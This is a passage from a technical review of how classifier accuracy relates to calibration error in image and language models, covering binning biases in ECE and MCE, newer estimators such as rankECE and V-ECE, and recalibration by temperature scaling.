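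Not every pair of models fits this trend. One large network pretrained on social media hashtags had an error rate 3 points lower than the smallest ViT's but an ECE 3 points higher.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 publicly available ImageNet models on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration and robustness to altered images. Its calibration error is the geometric mean of ECE and a class-wise error, which checks the probabilities for each class separately. With 1,000 classes, most of those probabilities are close to zero, so the class-wise error is tiny and the combined value is much smaller than an ordinary ECE. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and a class-wise error of 0.0005 combine to 0.005.

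Across all 326 models, more accurate ones tended to have lower calibration error, and the correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.05). In one passage, Hesse and colleagues omit accuracy from their list of qualities significantly correlated with calibration error, although it passes their own significance test.

This relationship may come partly from a few unusual groups. The vision-language models in one comparison, which classify ImageNet without training on its labels, had a mean accuracy of only 74% and nearly eight times the calibration error of comparable ordinary models. Including them makes high accuracy look more closely linked to good calibration. More accurate models had slightly higher calibration error among convolutional networks alone and slightly lower error among transformers, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

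Models with the same accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. Two transformers in the survey, DINOv2-B and Hiera-B, were both 85% accurate, but their calibration errors were 0.0011 and 0.0130. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* also reports calibration differences between models chosen for their similar ImageNet accuracy.

### Differences within a family

Minderer and colleagues found that, within most model families, larger models made fewer errors but had a slightly higher ECE, as Guo and colleagues had described. The trend was clearest after temperature scaling. Between a smaller and a larger ViT, for example, the error rate fell from 19.4% to 11.8% while ECE rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. The accuracy gain was about ten times the loss in calibration, and it mattered more in most of the practical cases they analyzed. The exception was the family pretrained on hashtags, in which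 larger models were better on both measures.

These results are compatible with the progress between families. At any given accuracy, the ViT models were better calibrated than the BiT models, and changing the size of a BiT model could not close the gap. Comparing AlexNet with ViT shows improvement in both accuracy and calibration, even though the two trade off within BiT. Minderer and colleagues also showed for BiT that the direction of the trend within a family can depend on the number of bins used to calculate ECE.

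The evidence on size is more mixed in a much larger collection of networks. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a library built for architecture search, the automated search for good network designs. The library contains 39,234 convolutional designs, each trained on three image datasets, for a total of 117,702 networks. The designs vary either in how their layers connect or in how wide the layers are, and within each group every network was trained for the same number of epochs.

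On CIFAR-10, calibration worsened over the first few increases in size and then improved. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it worsened as networks grew, with ECE rising from 3% for the narrowest networks to 8% for the widest. This fits the link between poor calibration and a large gap between training and test error, which a wide network can have on a hard dataset.

Tao and colleagues suggest that survivorship bias has made size look more harmful to calibration than it is. Researchers usually ignore designs with poor accuracy, so they rarely see small networks that are also badly calibrated. The library includes inaccurate designs as well as accurate ones.

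Across all the CIFAR-10 networks, there was no clear relationship between accuracy and calibration. Among those with more than 90% accuracy, the more accurate networks were better calibrated. This may be partly because confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add at most the error rate to a model's ECE. That limit is 10 percentage points for a network with 90% accuracy and 5 for one with 95%.

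The results also depended on the dataset. A design's calibration rank on CIFAR-10 was only weakly correlated with its rank on CIFAR-100. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the ranks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were negatively correlated. A design that is well calibrated on one dataset therefore may not be well calibrated on another.

### Matched groups of models

Hesse and colleagues also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. The table shows how the averages changed and the significance level of each difference.

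| Change | Models per group | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training set, convolutional networks | 14 | 0.82 to 0.84 (p < 0.2) | 0.0048 to 0.0026 (p < 0.05) |
| Larger training set, transformers | 16 | 0.81 to 0.84 (p < 0.05) | 0.0046 to 0.0027 (p < 0.05) |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 25 | 0.81 to 0.84 (p < 0.05) | 0.0034 to 0.0045 (not significant) |
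| Self-supervised pretraining, then training of the last layer only | 13 | 0.81 to 0.75 (p < 0.2) | 0.0047 to 0.0029 (p < 0.1) |
| Training on labelled and unlabelled images | 13 | 0.80 to 0.82 (p < 0.2) | 0.0048 to 0.0059 (not significant) |
| Training on images altered to mislead the network | 11 | 0.82 to 0.74 (p < 0.05) | 0.0056 to 0.0068 (p < 0.2) |

In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from images without labels before it learns the classes. When engineers then fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy clearly improved. Calibration error rose by about a third, but with 25 models per group a difference of that size could be due to chance. The evidence is too weak to show whether the method harms calibration or has no effect on it.

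Larger training sets improved both accuracy and calibration, although the evidence for the accuracy gain in convolutional networks was weak. Training on misleading images made both worse. Accuracy and calibration moved in opposite directions with some statistical support only when engineers trained just the last layer. In that case, the less accurate models were better calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, found that more pretraining data improved accuracy without consistently changing calibration. When the pretraining set for a small BiT model grew from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 1.82% and 1.85%. Hesse and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling, so the improvement they found may partly reflect a change in overall confidence that scaling would also have corrected. Some of their pairs also differ in more than data,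 such as the standard ResNet-50 and a BiT model with a modified design and its own training method.

### Before and after recalibration

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent ImageNet models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were more accurate than three established ones (ResNet-50, ViT and Swin Transformer) but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, while BEiT and EVA are transformers that learned to fill in hidden parts of images before they learned the classes. Temperature scaling reversed the order of the two models in the table.

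| Model | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 9.4% | 1.6% |

Before scaling, a buyer would have had to choose between ConvNeXt's accuracy and ViT's calibration. Afterwards, ConvNeXt was better on both.

The order changed because the recent models were underconfident. ConvNeXt got 86% of its predictions right. If its confidence was too low at every level, its mean confidence was about 77%. A temperature below 1 can remove most of an error like this. ViT's ECE was smaller before temperature scaling, but a single temperature could correct less of it.

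Minderer and colleagues had seen similar underconfidence in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study trained with label smoothing. To test the connection, they trained another EfficientNet with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the networks with some smoothing had the lowest ECE on both clean and corrupted images. After scaling, the network without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level of corruption. Label smoothing had therefore lowered the network's confidence but had not improved calibration beyond what temperature scaling could achieve.

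Mixup and label smoothing may also explain the underconfidence of ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, but Hekler and colleagues did not test this. They list the models' design, pretraining data and training methods as possible causes.

The two studies' findings thus differ mainly on confidence before recalibration. Minderer and colleagues found that newer families were better calibrated than older ones even after scaling. In Hekler and colleagues' study, scaling brought the recent models roughly level with the established ones. Six models are too few to establish a trend for a whole generation, but the second study shows that newer, more accurate models can have a high ECE without being overconfident.

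Recalibration can change how models rank by ECE. For the designs that Tao and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the rankings before and after temperature scaling were almost uncorrelated. Anyone who plans to rescale a model's outputs should therefore compare candidates after scaling.

### Altered and medical images

Underconfidence also explains why some recent models seem to become better calibrated on unfamiliar images. Hekler and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent models and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the established ones. On artificially corrupted images, the recent models' ECE also fell as the corruption became stronger, even though the models made more mistakes.

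Unfamiliar images cause overconfidence, which can offset a model's underconfidence on familiar ones, as with mixup ensembles. Minderer and colleagues had warned that such a model's confidence only happens to suit a certain amount of distribution shift, and that the model is not better calibrated in general.

The EVA results support this warning. Hekler and colleagues rescaled the model with a temperature chosen on clean images, which raised its ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of image corruption and 3.4 points at the highest. Rescaling had removed the underconfidence that offset the effect of the corruption. But chance cannot explain all of the recent models' advantage, because they still had a lower ECE than the established models under severe shift after every model had been recalibrated on clean images.

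Minderer and colleagues found that in most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean ImageNet images but better calibrated on strongly corrupted images. On several other altered versions of ImageNet, more accurate models also tended to have lower ECE.

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT to detect breast cancer in ultrasound images and pneumonia in chest X-rays, and to classify skin lesions and retinal scans. The datasets ranged from 780 to 109,309 images. On all four tasks, the two convolutional networks were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers, so the trade-off seen on ImageNet did not appear.

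The recent models' calibration was also no longer stable under shift. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They concluded that the stability on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs, rather than from the networks' design.

These results count against an earlier conjecture by Minderer and colleagues that networks without convolutions might be inherently better calibrated. They suggested this because ViT and MLP-Mixer were the best-calibrated families in their study. Hesse and colleagues compared 46 newer convolutional networks with 46 transformers of similar size and found the same average accuracy, 81%, and almost the same calibration error (0.0048 for the convolutional networks and 0.0046 for the transformers).

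### Satellite images and language models

Studies from 2026 have found similarly inconsistent relationships in other fields. In another paper called *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders on satellite and aerial photographs. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on its output.

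On clean images, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial photographs had a mean accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 3.4%. For those pretrained on ordinary photographs, the figures were 83.9% and 3.8%. An untrained baseline encoder was about ten points less accurate, at 73.9%, but almost as well calibrated, with an ECE of 3.9%.

When Lehmann and colleagues added moderately heavy artificial cloud to the images, mean accuracy across the 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, and nearly all the models became overconfident. The correlation between calibration rankings on clean and cloudy images was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Minderer and colleagues had found more stable rankings, with the best-calibrated models on clean ImageNet images staying among the best on altered ones. A correlation based on 16 encoders is imprecise, but it weakened with heavier corruption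 for all three kinds that Lehmann and colleagues tried.

Two language models can be almost equally accurate but differ widely in calibration. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about patient records. Llama-3.1-70B was right 95.7% of the time with an ECE of 12.3%, while Llama-3.3-70B was right 95.0% of the time with an ECE of 3.9%. Because Llama-3.1-70B was wrong 4.3% of the time, overconfidence can account for at most 4.3 points of its ECE, and at least 8 points must come from underconfidence.

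A model can also get a better calibration score only because it answers more questions correctly. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) considers two language models whose confidence follows the same pattern on right answers and the same pattern on wrong ones, so that only their accuracy differs. If accuracy is $a$, and mean confidence is $\mu_1$ on right answers and $\mu_0$ on wrong ones, the average overconfidence is

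$$a\mu_1 + (1-a)\mu_0 - a.$$

Suppose two models both have a mean confidence of 0.90 on right answers and 0.80 on wrong ones. The first is 60% accurate, so its overall mean confidence is 0.86 and it is overconfident by 26 points. The second is 80% accurate, so its overall mean confidence is 0.88 and it is overconfident by only 8 points, even though its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

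Something similar may happen in real models. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026), a study of factual knowledge in language models, found that larger and more accurate models generally had lower calibration error. It attributes this mainly to their higher accuracy and calls that concerning, because their confidence was not much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

In medicine, *MVC-Bench* (2026) examined models that process both images and text. It calculated the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets, separately for each combination of model and calibration method. With temperature scaling, ECE was often lower on datasets where accuracy was higher. With another method, which adds a penalty during training, ECE was consistently higher on those datasets. Each correlation covers a single model on easier and harder datasets, so these results do not show whether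 choosing a more accurate model would improve calibration.

### Why surveys cannot identify causes

Engineers raise a network's accuracy by changing its data, size, design or training, and each of these changes can affect confidence differently. Models usually differ in several of these respects at once, so a correlation between accuracy and calibration does not show which difference caused it. Hekler and colleagues say that separating the causes of underconfidence in recent models would require a large new set of training runs that change one factor at a time.

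Studies disagree about how training time affects calibration. In a controlled test, Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT models for different lengths of time on the same data. Longer pretraining lowered one model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Hesse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from published models, because networks trained for 300 or 600 epochs had lower calibration error than standard versions. But those networks also used a different loss, optimiser and method of distorting the training images, so longer training may not explain the improvement.

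Hesse and colleagues then measured the calibration of five ResNets, using only ECE. The average ECE was 4.0% for the standard versions, 10.3% for the 300-epoch versions and 8.5% for the 600-epoch versions. They interpreted this as agreeing with Minderer and colleagues that longer training worsens calibration in models of this type. But the networks trained for 600 epochs were better calibrated than those trained for 300, so other changes in training probably caused the increase in ECE over the standard versions.

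## Can the calibration scores themselves mislead?

These studies disagree partly because of how they measure calibration. Analysts compute ECE from a limited number of test cases, which is why the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) prefers the name "estimated calibration error". The result also depends on the bins they choose. A model's ECE can rise or fall by several points even if its calibration has not changed.

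### Wide bins hide gaps

ECE compares averages, so opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, give an extreme example with ten bins. A model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with a confidence of 0.58, all right. Both groups fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the mean confidence is 0.553 and the share right is 0.550, so the ECE is only 0.003. Bins half as wide would separate the two groups and give an ECE of

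$$0.45 \times 0.52 + 0.55 \times 0.42 = 0.465.$$

*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. A low ECE under one set of bins is therefore necessary for good calibration but does not guarantee it, as *h-calibration* also notes.

Recalibration methods that use bins, as ECE does, can look better than they are. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each confidence with the share of correct predictions in its bin on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, Nixon and colleagues found that it cut ECE from 2.4% to 0.7%. When they measured calibration error separately for each class, it fell only from 3.0% to 2.1%. On ImageNet, ECE fell by 78% and the class-by-class error by 19%.

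### Small bins create gaps

In a small bin, the share of correct predictions differs from their confidence by chance. If a bin holds $s$ predictions with confidence $p$, and each has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average size of the gap is about $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/s}$. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance gaps add up across bins instead of cancelling out.

| Predictions in the bin | Average chance gap at 0.80 | Average chance gap at 0.95 |
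|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 points | 6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) calculates this effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. For a perfectly calibrated yes/no model whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected score with $M$ equal-width bins and $n$ test cases is close to $M/(6n)$ instead of zero. An analyst who always allows 20 cases per bin would get about 0.008 however large the test set, the same score that a gap of 9 percentage points in every bin would produce.

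For ordinary ECE, the same reasoning gives a ceiling on the error that chance alone creates. If a perfectly calibrated model has accuracy $a$, then

$$\text{expected ECE} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

With 15 bins, 10,000 test images and 96% accuracy, the ceiling on the error that small bins can add to ECE is 0.8 points. When Wen and colleagues added mixup to a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, ECE rose from 1.8% to 6.4%, far more than small bins could cause. Stickland and Murray's BatchEnsemble raised ECE only from 1.25% to 1.57%. With their 5,000 images the ceiling is 1.1 points, so that loss of calibration may not be real.

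### Why small bins favour accurate models

The gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance are largest when half the predictions are right, and they shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. If two perfectly calibrated models have confidences near 0.80 and 0.95, with 100 predictions in each bin, their ECEs will be about 3.2% and 1.7%, so the more accurate model will seem better calibrated.

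Minderer and colleagues derived the bias for the squared gap in a bin. Let $A$ be 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\text{measured gap})^2\bigr] = (\text{true gap})^2 + \frac{1}{s}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[A, C]\bigr).$$

Above 50% accuracy, $\text{Var}[A]$ falls as accuracy rises, which reduces the bias. The covariance reduces the bias further if the model is more confident when it is right, as more accurate models are expected to be.

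This bias explains why the relationship between ECE and classification error among the temperature-scaled BiT models changed direction with the number of bins. Extra bins inflate the ECE of inaccurate models the most, so the more accurate models looked worse calibrated with few bins but better calibrated with enough of them.

For their main results, Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with about 400 images in each. Any remaining bias from small bins should make the smaller, less accurate models look worse calibrated, yet in most families those models had the lower ECE, so the trade-off within families is unlikely to be an artefact of small bins. Different versions of ECE ranked the models differently, but the set of models that no other model beat on both accuracy and calibration rarely changed.

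### No number of bins is safe

An analyst choosing the number of bins has to balance the gaps between confidence and accuracy that wide bins hide against the gaps that appear by chance when each bin holds few cases. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test cases, and the bound on the total bias shrinks at the same rate. Eight times as many test cases therefore justify only twice as many bins and halve the bound.

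Dropping the bins does not fully solve the problem. Chatterjee and Barber state a theorem that no method can accurately estimate the squared version of ECE for every possible model. Suppose one model's confidences are all close to 0.5, and each prediction has an even chance of being right. A second model has the same spread of confidences, but its predictions at each exact value are either always right or always wrong, with no pattern from one value to the next. If no exact value occurs twice in the test set, the data look the same for both models. But the true squared ECE is 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.125 for one of them. Real classifiers seldom behave so erratically, and estimators depend on the gap between confidence and accuracy changing fairly smoothly with confidence.

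### A perfect ECE for a useless model

Model A's ECE stayed at 0 even when it gave every case the same confidence. Such a model can also have a better ECE than a far more useful one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and one model gives every patient a 10% probability of being ill. Its ECE and MCE are both 0.

A second model assigns a 90% probability of illness to 100 patients, 80 of whom are ill, and a 1% probability to the other 900, 20 of whom are ill. Its ECE is 0.021, which is worse than the first model's. But its Brier score, computed on the probability of illness, is better, at 0.037 compared with 0.090. Choosing between the two by ECE would mean rejecting the model that identifies 80 of the 100 ill patients.

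### Rankings that change with the metric

ECE for classifiers with many classes checks only the top probability. A doctor may also care about the second most likely disease, so Nixon and colleagues proposed the static calibration error, which checks the probabilities for each of the $K$ classes and averages the results:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{M}\frac{n_{bk}}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

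Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of cases whose predicted probability for class $k$ falls in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}(b,k)$ is the share of them that belong to class $k$. A variant, the adaptive calibration error, uses bins with equal numbers of predictions.

One study combined five two-way choices in measuring calibration error: equal-width or adaptive bins, the top probability or all of them, classes pooled or separate, tiny probabilities included or excluded, and absolute or squared gaps. It used the resulting 32 metrics to rank eight ways of recalibrating one Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. Six of the eight methods came first on at least one metric. Temperature scaling came first on ordinary ECE and three closely related metrics but seventh on several others. Calibration errors are often small after recalibration, so some of these differences in ranking may be noise. But a claim that one method calibrates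 best may also hold only for the metric used to support it.

Adaptive bins gave steadier rankings. When the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, the average correlation between rankings was 0.59 with adaptive bins and 0.37 with equal-width ones. But where predictions are sparse, an adaptive bin can become very wide and hide gaps between confidence and accuracy. In class-wise scores, the many probabilities close to zero can swamp the few that matter. Leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01 helps, but the choice of threshold can also change the result.

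### When the worst bin matters

ECE weights each gap by the number of predictions, so it can improve while a small group of predictions gets much worse. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions with the same gap of 0.04 in every bin. Its ECE and MCE are both 0.04. A change in training then reduces the gap to 0.01 for 9,900 predictions and raises it to 0.30 for the other 100:

$$\text{ECE} = 0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.30 = 0.013, \qquad \text{MCE} = 0.30$$

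ECE has fallen by two thirds, but a user who relies on one of those 100 predictions is much worse off. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest minimising the worst-case gap (MCE) in high-risk applications. In some of their measurements, recalibration moved ECE and MCE in opposite directions. In the table, the BBQ method averages over many ways of binning, and the film-review network sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment.

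| Network | Recalibration | ECE before and after | MCE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Temperature scaling | 4.6%, 0.8% | 33.8%, 8.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | BBQ | 4.6%, 0.5% | 33.8%, 72.6% |
| Film reviews | Temperature scaling | 6.7%, 2.6% | 27.9%, 44.8% |

On CIFAR-10, BBQ has the better ECE (0.54%) but by far the worse MCE (72.6%). The bin with that 72.6% gap can hold at most 74 of the 10,000 test images, because a larger bin would push ECE above 0.54%. It may hold only two or three, in which case the gap is almost no evidence about the method. Guo and colleagues warn that MCE seems very sensitive to the binning and is less suited to small test sets.

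MCE is noisy because it reports the largest gap, which often comes from the smallest bin. Take ten perfectly calibrated predictions with a confidence of 0.55. The standard error of the share that are right is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{10}} = 0.16,$$

and in one sample out of five the gap will be 0.25 or more. Changing the bins can also change MCE a great deal. In an experiment in *TCE* (2023), a paper on testing calibration, MCE fell from 0.64 to 0.50 when the number of equally full bins went from 1,000 to 500. With equal-width bins it stayed at 0.88.

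A worst-case calibration figure is reliable only if the worst bin contains enough predictions. For a bin with accuracy near 0.55, estimating that accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 380 predictions. Achieving the same precision for the worst of 15 bins takes about 850 predictions per bin, because the analyst is picking the most extreme of 15 noisy results. Small bins can be merged with their neighbours until they reach a minimum size, but this may hide a gap. A confidence interval around each bin's gap then shows whether the largest gap could be due to chance.

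### Gaps by class and group

Even with unlimited data, MCE can miss people for whom a model is unreliable, because it groups predictions only by confidence. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.80. At one hospital, 672 of 800 are right, or 84%. At another, 128 of 200 are right, or 64%. Overall, 80% are right, so ECE and MCE are both 0, but the model is overconfident by 16 points at the second hospital. The standard error there is only about 3 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

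Calibration error can also vary between classes, as Nixon and colleagues found for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. For a user who knows which class or hospital a case belongs to, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is more relevant than the gap in a confidence bin. But small samples are still a problem. If an analyst searches through 100 small groups, the worst will look badly calibrated even if the model is well calibrated, so a gap found this way needs to be confirmed on new data.

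### When ECE rises and the other scores improve

A small change in ECE is hard to interpret. For example, in *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification*, Das, Dasgupta and Dutta (2025) recalibrated a ResNet-50 that classifies the contents of viruses used in gene therapy as empty, single-stranded DNA or double-stranded DNA.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
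| Accuracy | 83.2% | 83.5% |
| ECE | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Log loss | 0.425 | 0.410 |
| Brier score | 0.243 | 0.233 |
| Class-wise ECE, empty | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Class-wise ECE, single-stranded | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Class-wise ECE, double-stranded | 4.5% | 3.7% |

Overall ECE rose by a third after recalibration, although class-wise ECE fell for two of the three classes and both proper scores improved. The two kinds of ECE can disagree because overall ECE groups cases by their top probability, while class-wise ECE groups them by the probability of one class. Das and colleagues also found that recalibration raised the mean confidence of right predictions from 0.872 to 0.885 and barely changed that of wrong ones. Confidence therefore separated right from wrong predictions slightly better, which improves the proper scores but is not something ECE measures.

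One bin, from 0.5 to 0.6, accounted for 99% of the rise in ECE. Its mean confidence was 55% and its accuracy was 46%. The test set had only 310 cases, and this bin can have held at most about 75 of them, because with more its contribution would have exceeded the total ECE. In a perfectly calibrated bin of 75 cases, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, so a gap of 9 points is weak evidence of miscalibration. The improvements in log loss and Brier score are also small and come from the same 310 cases.

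### Better estimators

A debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of the chance error from each squared gap. This corrects for small bins but not for gaps that cancel within a wide bin, and the result can be negative. Smoothed estimators replace the bins with a weighted average over predictions with similar confidence. This avoids sharp boundaries, but someone still has to choose how wide a range of confidence to average over. One recent version chooses the range automatically, but its result is a smoothed quantity, not ECE itself.

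Chatterjee and Barber avoid this choice by comparing neighbours. Their method, rankECE, sorts the test cases by stated probability $x_i$ and multiplies the error of each case by that of the next one, where $o_i$ is the outcome:

$$\text{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(o_i - x_i)(o_{i+1} - x_{i+1})$$

If the model is calibrated, positive and negative products balance out. If neighbouring cases share a gap $r$, their product averages $r^2$. The expected result is never above the true squared ECE, and is close to it if the gap does not swing up and down too often. For four sentiment classifiers on Amazon product reviews, rankECE was closer to a reference value than binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers and poorly for the other two.

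The method applies to yes/no outcomes, such as whether a label is right, and it needs a lot of data. Chatterjee and Barber also turned it into a test of perfect calibration. With 1,000 predictions near 0.80, the test at the 5% level detects miscalibration only if rankECE exceeds about 0.008, which corresponds to a uniform gap of 9 percentage points.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead use recalibration to measure the error. They fit a recalibration rule on part of the test set and apply it to the rest. For yes/no problems, the estimate is

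$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(o_i - x_i),$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if the rule would raise the probability and −1 if it would lower it. If the rule always picks the right direction, the expected result is the true ECE. A wrong direction can only lower it, so on average the method never exaggerates miscalibration. A variant reports overconfidence and underconfidence separately, and the two add up to the total.

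To test the estimators on classifiers with a known calibration error, Berta and colleagues fitted a separate model to the real outcomes of 344 classifiers of tabular data and drew new labels from its probabilities. For yes/no problems, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. V-ECE was also the most accurate of five estimators for problems with more than two classes.

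V-ECE, however, tends to underestimate calibration error. Its median estimate was 84% of the true ECE on yes/no problems and 72% of the corresponding error on the others. The estimators that reuse the same cases were better at ranking models by ECE on yes/no problems, perhaps because they overestimate similar models by similar amounts. Many of the yes/no classifiers were nearly calibrated, and the benchmark included no image or language models.

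An analyst can estimate the noise in any of these scores with a bootstrap, which resamples the test set with replacement many times and recomputes the score each time. When comparing two models, the analyst should use the same resampled cases for both, so that the interval describes the difference between their scores. Bootstrapping increases the bias of binned ECE, because each resample adds new chance gaps between confidence and accuracy to those already in the test set. The interval for a perfectly calibrated model can therefore lie entirely above zero.

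Simulation gives a fairer baseline. The analyst keeps the model's confidences, randomly marks each prediction right with probability equal to its confidence and wrong otherwise, and computes ECE with the same bins. Repeating this many times shows the range of ECEs the model would get if it were perfectly calibrated. A measured ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

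## Does recalibration after training remove the trade-off?

An engineer with some spare labelled data can often correct a network's probabilities without changing the labels it predicts. Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the two CIFAR-100 networks they had compared, the old LeNet and the ResNet, which was more accurate but worse calibrated.

| | LeNet before | LeNet after | ResNet before | ResNet after |
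|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 44.92% | 44.92% | 27.83% | 27.83% |
| ECE | 4.85% | 2.02% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| MCE | 10.25% | 5.22% | 35.50% | 4.74% |
| Log loss | 1.66 | 1.66 | 1.50 | 1.04 |

Before scaling, a user had to choose between the ResNet's more accurate labels and the LeNet's better-calibrated confidences. After scaling, the ResNet was better on every row. Guo and colleagues repeated the correction on 19 combinations of network and dataset, covering photographs, house numbers, news articles and film reviews. Log loss fell in all 19. ECE fell in all but one, a network for sorting news articles whose ECE was already below 1%. MCE rose in three cases. Finding the temperature took a fraction of a second.

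### What one temperature can fit

Write $\beta = 1/T$, and let $q_{ik}$ be the probability of class $k$ for example $i$ after scaling. The log loss on the held-out data is then

$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Bigl(\log\sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Bigr), \qquad L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Bigl(\sum_k q_{ik}z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Bigr).$$

Let $L'$ be the derivative of the average log loss with respect to the inverse temperature $1/T$. At the best temperature $L'$ is zero, so the average logit under the model's predicted probabilities equals the average logit of the true class. The slope of $L'$ is the average variance of the logits under those probabilities. This is never negative, so every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum, and a search cannot settle on a worse temperature.

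This is a single condition on the whole dataset, so calibration errors in opposite directions can remain even when it is met. If models A and B from the constructed example are treated as yes/no classifiers, A's best temperature is 1, because A is already calibrated, and B's is about 2.35. Scaling lowers B's confidence from 0.99 to 0.88 in the large group and from 0.72 to 0.60 in the small one. B's ECE falls from 0.096 to 0.029, and its log loss falls from 0.605 to 0.434, which is now better than A's 0.468. But B was calibrated on the small group before scaling and is now underconfident there by 0.12, so its MCE has not fallen. The 104 errors in the large group also still have the same confidence as the correct predictions there.

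With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change which of two cases has the higher confidence. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and another has 0.55, 0.45 and almost 0. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 0.45 and the second to 0.53. A system that passes its least confident cases to a person may therefore pass different cases after scaling, and the new selection may be better or worse.

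The method often works better on real networks than on model B. Guo and colleagues also tried vector scaling, which fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class, and the multipliers came out nearly equal, so a single multiplier for all classes had already corrected most of the miscalibration.

### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

If a temperature can remove most of the calibration error at the end, engineers need not worry about it during training. Berta and colleagues build a training procedure on this idea. Calibration error and refinement error usually reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise that suits neither. They choose the epoch by refinement error alone:

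1. After each epoch, find the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the validation data.
2. Record that loss as an estimate of the refinement error.
3. At the end, keep the weights from the epoch with the lowest recorded loss, and apply a temperature fitted on the validation data.

In theory, the refinement error is the loss after the best possible recalibration, but searching over every possible recalibration rule would overfit a finite validation set. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it overfits little. Cross-validation, which fits and scores the temperature on separate cases, worked no better than using the same cases for both.

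The table compares three ways of choosing the epoch. All results are test averages over ten runs, after temperature scaling.

| Network and dataset | Epoch chosen by | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Log loss | 94.6% | 0.161 | 0.6% |
| | Accuracy | 95.1% | 0.155 | 0.7% |
| | Refinement | 95.1% | 0.154 | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Log loss | 73.2% | 1.015 | 1.9% |
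| | Accuracy | 73.1% | 1.001 | 1.8% |
| | Refinement | 73.0% | 0.983 | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Log loss | 78.4% | 0.798 | 2.0% |
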